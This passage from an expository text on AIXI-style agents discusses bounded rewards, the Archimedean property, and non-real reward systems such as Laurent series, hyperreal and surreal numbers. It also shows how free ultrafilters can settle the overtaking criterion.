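| 100,000 | 25% | 50% |
| 10^12 | 50% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10^30 | 50% | 1 in 5 × 10^24 |

With S = 1, the agent is so close to its ceiling that doubling its success hardly matters. Setting S = 10^12 solves that problem, but the agent will then stake everything on a 1 in 10 million chance. With S = 10^30, a hypothesis that needs 80 more bits than its rivals has enough weight to make AIXI take the gamble. A generous bound is therefore not a safe default, and the designer has to guess roughly how much is attainable, possibly before anyone knows much about the universe.

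The designer could avoid guessing by measuring success in each possible world as a share of the most that any policy could achieve there. This is the earlier division by B, done separately for each hypothesis. It works only where that maximum is finite. Oddly, if two worlds are equally likely and the agent could save at most ten people in one and a billion in the other, saving all ten counts as much as saving the billion.

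### Values beyond the real numbers

Another response is to blame the number system. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) starts from the Archimedean property of the real numbers: any positive amount, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other amount. Some values may not behave like this. A surgical robot might face a series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient.

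Real-valued rewards cannot represent this if "significantly worse" always means a difference of at least some fixed amount. Each procedure would lower the reward by at least that amount, so the reward would eventually fall below any number assigned to the patient's death. Rewards of −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on, with −1 for death, keep the order, but the differences between successive procedures shrink towards zero.

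Alexander responds to the idea that a very large number could stand in for infinity by describing an environment with two buttons. The red button always pays 1. The blue button pays an infinite reward, ω, on every press whose number is a power of 2 (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on), and nothing on other presses. Suppose a designer replaces ω with a million. After press 1,048,576 of the blue button, the next payment is another 1,048,576 presses away, and pressing the red button that many times earns more than a million. The agent therefore gives up on the blue button, which it should never do under the true rewards. The designer could make the payments grow with the waiting time, but would need to know the right answer beforehand.

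Alexander concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, since a generally intelligent agent could at least attempt such tasks. This conclusion is too strong, because an agent can attempt a task without receiving a reward that measures it perfectly. But Alexander is right that some orderings of value cannot be represented by real numbers.

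Alexander suggests either telling the agent which of two outcomes is better, without any numbers, or taking rewards from a larger number system. Three systems are candidates:

- Formal Laurent series are sums of powers of an infinitely small quantity ε. A value such as 5ε^(−1) + 2 is infinite, and two values are compared by the first coefficient in which they differ. These are fairly practical, but Alexander proves that they still obey a weaker form of the Archimedean property.
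- The hyperreal numbers escape that restriction. Their construction depends on a free ultrafilter, an object that provably exists but that nobody can exhibit.
- The surreal numbers contain both of the other systems. Alexander considers them the most promising, but hesitates to call them practical.

The first problem for an AIXI-like definition is that finite rewards would matter only for breaking ties. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive weight. If an action has even a 2^(−1000) chance of earning ω, its expected reward is infinite and exceeds that of any action that can earn only finite rewards. This suits a critic who thinks infinite totals are infinitely important, but it means the agent's least likely hypotheses can determine what it does.

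The weighted sum over environments can also fail to be a Laurent series, which must have a highest order of infinity. If one environment gives a reward of ε^(−1), another ε^(−2), another ε^(−3) and so on, each with a positive weight, their sum has no highest order. Limiting the order would avoid this, but the coefficients would still be real numbers, so De Blanc's argument would apply to each one, and each would need a bound.

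Number systems that include infinite numbers do not give infinite sums an obvious value. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are all below ω, but also below ω − 1 and ω/2, and there is no smallest number above them all. The hyperreals can assign a value to such a sum by treating the sequence of running totals as a number. For the sum over environments, that value can depend on the order of the environments.

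The same device can complete the overtaking criterion. A free ultrafilter specifies which sets of steps are decisive, and for any set, either it or its complement is decisive. In Jonsson's example with c = 0.5, u is ahead after odd steps and v after even ones, so u wins if the odd steps are decisive and v wins otherwise. The ultrafilter always gives an answer, but some free ultrafilters favour the odd steps and others the even ones, and nothing about the two streams determines which ultrafilter to use.
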